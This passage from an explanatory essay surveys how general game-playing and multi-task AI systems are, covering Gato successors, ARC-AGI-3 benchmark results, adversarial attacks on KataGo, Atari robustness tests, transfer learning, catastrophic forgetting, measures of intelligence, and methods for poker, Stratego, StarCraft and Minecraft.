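RoboCat learned new tasks from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, including tasks using an arm and three-fingered hand that had not appeared in its original training. To combine the new skills in one network, Bousmalis and colleagues let each specialised copy practise its task on its own, added the recordings to the original data, and trained a new generalist on everything. They ran this cycle once, and the new version was better at its existing tasks and learned others faster. With this method, each new skill requires training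 the generalist again from the beginning.

Outside robotics, most researchers stopped training generalist agents from scratch. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) describe Gato as the network trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks so far. They write that most later agents stayed within one area, such as robot arms or web browsing, and that the cost of training from scratch led researchers to build on existing language and image models.

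GEA, from Apple, shows how much this change helped. Szot and colleagues started with an existing model that understands text and images and trained it on 2.2 million successful episodes from robots, games, navigation and Android phones. They trained a small version in five ways, and the table compares three of them. The figures are success rates, except for Procgen, where they are percentages of the expert's score.

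| Small GEA | Picking up objects in a simulated house | Table-top robot arm (CALVIN) | Procgen video games | Android phone tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-and-image model, trained on all domains | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| The same model, trained on the one domain | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| No earlier training on text or images | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

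Training on the other domains helped in every column, but only a little, except on the table-top arm, for which the robot data contains many similar examples. This matches the results on Gato's held-out tasks. Earlier training on ordinary pictures and text helped far more. In the other two versions, Szot and colleagues kept this earlier training for only the part of the model that processes text or only the part that processes images. Keeping it for the image part helped more in all five domains, and for the video games it gave the full benefit.

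The full GEA also had a second stage of training, by trial and error, in three of its domains. Its score rose from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects, from 36.1% to 44.0% in the Procgen games and from 15.5% to 50.0% at planning household chores, while its average elsewhere barely changed. Szot and colleagues attribute the gain to practice at recovering from mistakes. Recordings of experts contain few mistakes, so a network trained only to imitate them can slip into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make worse mistakes. Atari was not one of the three domains, which may partly explain why GEA's Atari score is hardly better than Gato's.

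Szot and colleagues state that GEA cannot control arbitrary robots or operate in arbitrary environments without further training. Their tests mostly varied details of known tasks, such as the house, the background or the wording of the instruction.

Google DeepMind applied the same method to commercial video games with SIMA 2, announced in November 2025. SIMA 2 uses the company's Gemini language model, sees only the screen, and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can follow instructions in ordinary language, such as to find wood or build a shelter, even in games it was not trained on. DeepMind measured whether it completed such instructions, and nobody has claimed that it beats skilled players.

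### Language models at chess

Language models are the most widely used networks that do many tasks with one set of weights, and chess is a familiar way to measure them. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's competition platform, opened its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament between eight language models, none of them built for the game. The models received the position as text, had no search program to try out moves, and forfeited a game if they repeatedly proposed illegal moves.

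OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's level at about 1,200 Elo and Grok 4's at about 800, the range of a casual player. Carlsen is rated above 2,800, and engines such as Stockfish and Leela are far stronger. These numbers describe 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. But the gap between the language models and the engines was enormous, even though chess has a huge written record and a single specialised method had reached superhuman play eight years earlier.

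### Games that are new to the player

Language models have read a lot about chess, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests them on games they haven't read about. The games are small and turn-based and come with no instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize (2026), players can't memorise the scored games because they are hidden. People can solve all of them.

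It is therefore a strict test of unseen tasks. The weights stay fixed, and the player has to learn each game while playing it, which Gato could not do from its prompts.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Models that came out soon afterwards did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a new high of 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, and 99.9% under a different set-up.

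The two Astra figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes the game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game, and it decides what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down.
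- The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that the model's own developer built for managing memory. For Astra, the model's private reasoning stays available from one request to the next, and a long history is condensed when it takes up too much room.

The models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they act. ARC Prize ran Astra at each level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
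|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needs the extra reasoning when it has the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. This suggests that Astra lost most of its points on the Standard harness by forgetting what it had worked out, rather than by failing to understand the games.

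The argument about which score counts began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Its official score was 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes that score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

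Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, and comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it did in print, mixes the two setups. The adapter seems the more natural test of whether a trained system can learn an unfamiliar game. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the adapter's memory features are general and contain nothing about these games. Even the lower score is more than a hundredfold rise in under six months.

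Reed and colleagues named memory as Gato's main limitation in learning from prompts, and de Freitas listed it among the things to scale. The 2022 forecast has held up well on that point.

Astra also plays efficiently. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually finished in about as many actions as a person would, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

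Astra's notes from the Standard harness give some idea of how it does this. It recorded each object's position, the rules it had inferred and its planned steps in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a small maze solver for one game, then extended it to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize keeps that test separate from the scores because the human players had no such tools.

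This ability may be less general than it appears, because some of the games are public and developers can train their models on similar ones, even though the scored games are hidden. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes of Opus 5's jump, which Anthropic had not explained. If that is right, part of the progress is the kind of transfer that Gato showed with its blocks, from many similar tasks to one more. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

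As with Atari, the result has to be read against the human baseline. ARC Prize did not choose its players for skill, so Astra's result means it plays better than a typical person who is new to a game. That is better than the merely competent play of Gato, GEA or o3 at chess, and Astra had not seen the games before. It is still unclear whether Astra's play is strong in the way AlphaZero's is, because no one has spent years getting good at these games and there is no specialised program to play against.

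## How narrow is each trained system?

Each trained AlphaZero or Atari system is narrow in the sense that it has learned only one game. It is less clear how far its skill extends. Researchers have tested this with unusual opponents, altered versions of the game, and other games.

### A strange way to beat a Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other networks purely to beat it. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and changed AlphaZero's training recipe:

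- The new network, called the adversary, plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. It therefore learns to exploit KataGo, not to copy it.
- When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network but can't see its weights.
- The adversary begins against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it starts to win, it moves on to stronger ones that search more.

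The adversary learned to exploit KataGo's habit of passing too early when playing without search. Under the scoring rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even ones that cannot avoid capture. When KataGo passed while behind on points, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. These wins show little about how well KataGo plays Go, since human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones.

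Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against this patched version. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

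| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

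Nobody outside DeepMind can train an adversary against AlphaZero itself. But Timbers and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, trained one that won 65% of games against a replica running 800 simulations per move, the number AlphaZero used in training. The original therefore probably has similar weaknesses.

### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, the developer of KataGo responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The old adversary stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

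Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, an adversary looked for new attacks over nine rounds, and KataGo trained against each of them. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
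|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

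In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

The defences helped. Each round of the arms race produced a version of KataGo that soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games, and the long-ring attack nearly stopped working against a deeper search. But the next adversary usually found another variant of the ring. These variants look almost the same to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned each variant without learning what they have in common.

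Because the transformer also failed, convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. Two copies of KataGo would probably rarely build these rings, so ordinary training gives the network few chances to learn about them.

KataGo remains superhuman against anyone who plays normal Go, and years of public use had not exposed the weakness. Defending against any one known attack is fairly easy, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. However, a novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on a great many examples. This is a good reason to doubt that strong play implies the kind of understanding a strong human player has.

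### Atari games made easier

If an Atari agent has learned how a game works, making the game easier should not hurt it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with HackAtari, a tool that alters a running game by overwriting values in the console's memory. It offers more than 224 variations across 33 games. One variation of *Freeway*, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. A variation of *Kangaroo* removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

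Blüml and colleagues tested agents, including DQN and several later model-free methods, on about 30 variations of 17 games without further training. Each agent had been trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The average score of every agent fell significantly on the variations.

They then compared agents with people on one altered version of each of 15 games. About 130 people, none of them professional gamers, took part online. Each practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on the original version and 15 minutes on the altered one. People's scores rose on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, mostly by a lot. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars as well as larger rewards, and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze was different. IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the agents that learn directly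 from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

In *Pong*, an agent can play well for the wrong reason. The computer's paddle follows the ball's height, so an agent can tell where the ball is by watching that paddle. One variation freezes the computer's paddle while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before and the game is no harder, but agents that relied on the paddle start to miss.

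The comparison probably overstates the gap between agents and people. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. The study measured each player's change from its own starting level, and the participants were beginners who were still improving, while the agents started from high scores. IMPALA's average on the variations was still above the human reference level. These points don't explain why an agent gets worse at crossing a road when the traffic stops.

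The study did not include MuZero or Agent57. Both also train on one fixed version of each game, so they could probably fail in the same way, although Agent57 encounters a wider range of situations because it is trained to seek novelty.

Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels did better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one type lost only about 20% overall. They still did badly on most gameplay changes, so seeing a game as objects is not enough to understand its rules.

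### Carrying a network to another board game

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, studied whether an AlphaZero-style network trained on one game could be useful in another. They used a network design that works on any board size. Their games came from Ludii, a library that describes hundreds of games in a common format, so a program could match equivalent parts of two games. For instance, the input plane that marks one player's stones in Hex corresponds to the one in Go. The program copied the weights attached to matching planes and all the weights in the middle of the network.

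Researchers trained a network on each game for 20 hours, then moved it to another game without further training and had it play 300 games against a network trained on that second game from the start.

Networks often transferred successfully to a larger board of the same game. They sometimes won more than half their games there, and in a few cases all of them, probably because games on a small board are shorter and the networks had played many more of them in their 20 hours of training. Networks moved to a smaller board usually won less than 50% of their games, and those moved to a different game mostly won close to 0%.

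The main exception was shogi. A network trained on Minishogi, a version with a smaller board and fewer pieces, won 97% of its games at full shogi against the network trained on full shogi. Again, this partly reflects how little the full-shogi network could learn in 20 hours. But it also shows that training on a similar enough game can help a network more than spending the same time on the game it will be tested on.

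Soemers and colleagues then gave the moved networks another 20 hours of training in the new game. This generally helped among games in which players try to make a line of pieces. In other cases the networks would have done better to start from random weights. Those trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often remained far below 50% at ordinary Hex even after the extra training.

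A network can also learn several board games together. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) replaced AlphaZero's network with a transformer that handles boards of different sizes, and trained it on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello at once. An extra input identifies the game. The baseline for the table's Elo ratings is Fujita's own AlphaZero, trained separately for each game and board. "Minimax" is a simple search program with a hand-coded evaluation function.

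| Game and board | AlphaZero | Shared network | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4, 7×6 | 2114 | 1950 | 1012 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 2038 | 2024 | 1472 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 1996 | 1910 | 1140 |
| Connect 4, 5×4 (not in its training) | 1769 | 1402 | 1316 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 (not in its training) | 1807 | 1656 | 1348 |
| Othello, 6×6 (not in its training) | 2034 | 1090 | 1363 |

The shared network came close to the specialists on the three boards it trained on. It did worse than the simple search program on a smaller Othello board, although the rules were the same. A network of the same design trained only on 8×8 Othello reached 1819 on the small board, so learning three games seems to have made the shared network less flexible at Othello.

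These were small experiments on home computers, and their version of AlphaZero was far weaker than DeepMind's. Other researchers have built larger models that play several games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) mentions one, MAV, that combines a transformer with planning. These models use the same weights for different games, but skill in one position on one board doesn't necessarily carry over to a position that a person would find easier.

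### Why does a second game erase the first?

Fujita's network trained on its three games at the same time. A network that learns one game and then trains only on another usually loses its skill at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A toy network with weights *a* and *b*, inputs *x* and *y*, and output *ax* + *by* shows how this happens.

1. Game A requires an output of 2 when *x* and *y* are both 1, so *a* + *b* must equal 2. Training from zero ends at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.
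2. Game B requires an output of 0 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so *a* must be 0. Training now lowers *a* to 0. It leaves *b* at 1, because *b* has no effect on the output when *y* is 0.
3. Back in game A, the output is 1 instead of 2.

The weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would suit both games, so the network has enough capacity for both. Training on a mixture of the two would find these weights, but training on game B alone would not raise *b*. Real networks have millions of weights, and the same thing happens to many of them at once. Gato avoided this problem because it was trained on a mixture of all its tasks.

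Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a DQN agent on ten Atari games, one after another, returning to each several times. They added up its human-normalised scores, capped at 1 per game, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1, and the agent could play at most one game at any moment.

Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes important weights harder to change. While the network learns task B, its loss is

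*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · *F*ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over all weights *i*

Here *L*_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after training on task A, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In effect, a spring pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

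With this method the agent learned to play several of the games, but its total score was still lower than that of ten separate DQNs. The toy network suggests one reason. The method penalizes changes to the network's two weights equally, and with λ = 1 and squared-error losses, training on game B stops at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, where the output is wrong by 0.5 in both games. Because the method protects each weight separately, it misses the solution in which *b* rises to make up for the fall in *a*.

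Forgetting has proved hard to eliminate. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the Rainbow agent had lost everything it learned about a game by the time it returned to that game. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that even different stages of one game need quite different weights, although *Pong* seems to be an exception. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls learning tasks in sequence one of the major unresolved problems in machine learning.

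A laboratory can easily preserve a network's old skill by saving a copy of the weights before retraining. If it wants both chess and shogi, it can store two networks and load whichever it needs. This raises the question of whether a collection of narrow players amounts to a general system.

### Where does the generality lie?

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. In the extreme case, a program that stores the right answer for nearly every situation could play superbly without being able to handle anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out several weights and averages, his formula scores a learner on each task by

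difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term is large when the test situations differ a lot from those in training. Chollet also warns against confusing a process with its product. A chess program is the product of its developers' intelligent work, and its strength at chess is not a sign that it could do such work itself. With the ARC puzzles, from which ARC-AGI-3 descends, he tried to test for new skills.

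In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job such as translating text or designing a circuit. The building blocks behind them, such as learning algorithms and network designs, can be very general. AI research is itself a set of jobs, so services can increasingly do that too, and the collection gets better at producing new services. In this view, AI as a whole could eventually do any job that people want done without anyone building a single agent that can do everything.

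Opponents of this view say that a method able to produce any specialist on demand is already a general system. A computer is no less general because it runs one program for spreadsheets and another for music, and the AlphaZero program, its chips and a simple switch that loads the right weights could likewise be counted as one player of many games. The strongest reply is that the method doesn't yet do all the work of producing a specialist. For AlphaZero, people wrote the rules into the search, designed the encodings and set the exploration noise. As programs take over more of that work, it matters less in practice which view is right. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the result behaves like one agent with its own goals, which matters a great deal for safety.

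Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a single number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

*V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, scaled between 0 and 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much, so simple environments dominate the sum. The measure rewards breadth without anyone having to choose a list of tasks, but nobody can compute it exactly because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. A mediocre all-rounder and a brilliant specialist can also get the same total.

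*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's depth and breadth separately. Depth runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", better than everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. The scheme lists both AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman and narrow. This is a fair description of how they play, but it omits what made AlphaZero remarkable, which is that the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, while Stockfish's developers had put years of work into chess alone.

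### Chess first, then shogi

AlphaZero is a good test of these accounts. It started its shogi training from random weights, so its chess training did not reduce the training it needed for shogi.

| Account | What it rates | What follows for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency at gaining new skills | A low score, because each game took a huge amount of practice on top of the rules and a ready-made search |
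| Drexler | The services and the process that develops them | Two services from one general process, with the fresh start as a development cost |
| The method as the general system | The program that produces the players | A general learner of board games that gets no better at learning |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all environments | Credit for both games if the agent is the whole learning program, but only for chess if it is the finished chess network |
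| *Levels of AGI* | Depth and breadth of a finished system | Two superhuman narrow systems |

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores whether an agent has to start afresh on each new task, because it scores the agent in each environment separately, as though it had just been switched on. The agent loses reward while it is still learning, but it gets no credit for remembering chess when it starts shogi. Remembering chess could earn it more reward in an environment that contained both games in sequence, but that environment would be only one term in the sum.

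The accounts would differ more clearly if starting from a chess network had halved the training needed for shogi. *Levels of AGI* would still class both finished systems as superhuman and narrow. For Drexler, the second service would have taken less training to develop. Chollet's measure would reflect the saving, but it would also count the chess knowledge as prior knowledge. The change would matter most for the view that the method is the general system, since a learner that got faster with every game could master many games with less and less training for each. Soemers and colleagues found savings of this kind between closely related games such as Minishogi and shogi, but they also found that earlier training could be a handicap even between two versions of Hex.

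## What did it take to carry these methods to other kinds of problem?

Chess, shogi, Go and the Atari games look very different, but they share features that make learning by trial and error easy:

- A cheap simulator. A program can play out each game exactly and much faster than people can.
- A clear score. The rules settle who won a board game, and an Atari game keeps a running total.
- A fixed set of actions. The player always chooses from the same list of joystick or board moves.
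- Unlimited restarts. Losing costs nothing, so a learner can play millions of games.
- Little or nothing hidden. Both players see the whole board, and an Atari screen shows most of what affects the next few seconds.

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed similar advantages for Go in *AlphaGo, in context* (2017). He added that Go involves no chance, that a game lasts only about 200 moves, and that programmers had huge collections of human games to learn from. A robot picking goods off a warehouse shelf has almost none of these advantages. AlphaGo Zero showed within months that Go programs didn't need the human games, but it still relied on the rest of the list. Grosse and Ba told their students in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22* that board games are fully observed and deterministic.

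Since then, researchers have taken on problems that lack one or more of these features, and have had to add something each time.

### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

Chance alone is fairly easy to handle, as Stochastic MuZero did with backgammon, because dice, unlike an opponent with hidden cards, don't react to how anyone plays.

AlphaZero's search looks for the best move in a position. Rock-paper-scissors has no best move, since any predictable choice loses to the right reply, and the only safe policy is to play each option at random a third of the time. Poker has a more complicated version of the same problem. A big bet with a weak hand works only if the player also bets big with strong hands, so the value of an action depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

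Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2023), in *Student of Games*, combined AlphaZero's approach with one that poker programs use, counterfactual regret minimisation. The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than the player's current mix of actions. The algorithm adds up these regrets, *R*, over many rounds and then plays each action in proportion to its positive total:

π(*a*) = max(*R*(*a*), 0) / Σ max(*R*(*b*), 0), summed over all actions *b*

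If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, the player next raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. When both players do this repeatedly in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

Student of Games makes three changes to AlphaZero's recipe:

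- The network's input includes beliefs, which are probabilities for each hand that each player might hold. It outputs a value for every such hand, not one value for the position.
- The search alternates between updating regrets and extending the tree towards the most relevant continuations.
- Training uses the results of games and also runs new searches on situations that came up inside earlier searches.

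In chess each player has only one possible "hand", so the beliefs about hands become certain and the same program works. It beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they rarely see. It also played chess and Go well, but was clearly weaker than AlphaZero at both.

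This approach works poorly when a lot of information is hidden, because the beliefs must cover every possibility. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has over 10³³ possible arrangements. *AlphaZe∗∗* cited Stratego in 2023 as a game where ReBeL, an earlier belief-based method, scaled badly.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, got round the problem with a program named Ataraxos, which guesses at a few likely arrangements instead of tracking all of them:

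1. A policy and value network learns from self-play, starting from random weights. Self-play with hidden information tends to go round in circles, much as two rock-paper-scissors players would chase each other's last move. A penalty therefore pulls the policy towards random play. Both the penalty and the size of each update start large and shrink together as training goes on.
2. A second network studies the finished player's games and learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.
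3. During a real game, the program samples several plausible arrangements, plays out candidate moves under each, and makes one more learning update that applies only to the current decision.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer could study the program between games over three weeks, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won 2 of their 40 games against it. These results are strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman, but not that nobody can exploit it. The Go program KataGo, for example, had a weakness to ring attacks that persisted through years of public use.

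Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industry efforts had cost millions and fallen short of the best players. Sokota and colleagues also applied the techniques to Barrage, a faster form of Stratego, where the program beat three two-time world champions. It set new records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

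Each game still needed its own networks. In Stratego, the network that arranges the pieces has a different design and learning rate from the one that moves them. Ataraxos also depended on a custom simulator that runs millions of game steps a second.

### Long games in real time

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build armies in real time and see only what is near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar, presented in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind dropped the tree search for this system.

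One addition for StarCraft was human data. The network first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded human games, which already put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept it from drifting too far from human play, because random exploration almost never finds a workable strategy in the game.

The other was a league, in which DeepMind kept past versions of the agent as opponents, because an agent that trains only against itself can forget how to beat its old strategies. DeepMind also trained "exploiters", mainly to find flaws in the strongest agents so that those agents could learn to fix them. Wang and colleagues' adversaries searched for flaws in KataGo in a similar way, but only after KataGo had finished training. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server.

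*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 through self-play, without human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes play for about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions. With so many decisions before anyone wins, the final result is weak evidence about any one of them, so the researchers wrote a detailed reward by hand, with points for gold, experience, kills and destroyed buildings.

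Such rewards can make heroes selfish, so OpenAI blended each hero's reward with the team's:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

OpenAI set the "team spirit" τ low at first, so that each hero could learn which of its own actions led to rewards, and raised it later to encourage cooperation. It used scripts for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 heroes. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions, OG, in both games of their match.

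The project trained its main system over ten months, while the game and the network's design kept changing. The team transferred the old weights into a new version of the network more than twenty times to avoid starting over. They then trained a new system from scratch with the final design. It took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and won 98% of its games against the original. Much of the time and computation spent on a new domain evidently goes to finding out what works.

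Schmid and colleagues name AlphaStar among the advances that each mastered a single game and clearly used specialised knowledge. OpenAI Five also fits that description. Neither team showed that its method would work on the other's game without a lot of new work.

### Open worlds with rare rewards

The Dreamer algorithm came closest to working across very different domains with fixed settings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), its third version uses the same settings on over 150 tasks, including Atari, simulated robots, 3D mazes and *Minecraft*.

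Like MuZero, Dreamer learns a model of its domain, but it uses the model differently:

1. The agent plays and stores what it sees.
2. A world model learns to compress each observation into a code. From the code and the chosen action it predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original image.
3. Two further networks practise inside the model on imagined sequences of 16 steps. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the reward to come.
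4. In the real domain, the actor picks each action directly, with no look-ahead.

Dreamer's results suggest that predicting images helps, although MuZero's designers had avoided it. Dreamer's performance fell far more when the team stopped image reconstruction from shaping the model's codes than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping them. A likely reason is that rewards alone give a model too little to learn from, as EfficientZero's designers had found with MuZero.

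Most of Dreamer's other innovations keep numbers from different domains on similar scales. For example, Dreamer compresses large numbers before predicting them, as MuZero does, but with a different formula:

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1)

Dreamer compresses scores with a logarithm, which turns a score of 20 into about 3.0 and a score of 200,000 into about 12.2. It also divides large returns by their typical range, so that a fixed bonus for varied behaviour has a similar effect across tasks. It doesn't enlarge small returns, because an agent that had found no real reward yet would then start chasing noise.

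Trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, Dreamer scored higher than MuZero while using a fraction of the computing power. It matched or beat specialised algorithms on most of the other benchmarks, although EfficientZero kept the record on Atari 100k.

*Minecraft* was the most demanding test. To get a diamond, a player must find or craft 12 items in order, in a world that differs each time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Dreamer received only sparse rewards for reaching these items, with no human examples and no sequence of easier lessons. It found diamonds in each of its ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found one.

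An earlier system, VPT, had obtained diamonds by learning from recordings of human players and then practising, using 720 graphics processors for nine days. Dreamer used one for the same length of time, but its task was easier. VPT controlled the game through a keyboard and mouse, while Dreamer could craft items with single actions. Dreamer's designers also made blocks break faster, because random exploration would almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

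"One configuration" also excludes the replay ratio, which is how much the network trains for each step of play. The team chose this ratio to suit each benchmark's budget. Setting it takes much less work than retuning an algorithm, and Dreamer is probably the best example so far of a method that people can move to a new domain without much expertise. But it still trains a new network for every task and needs a simulator.

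### Mathematics as a game

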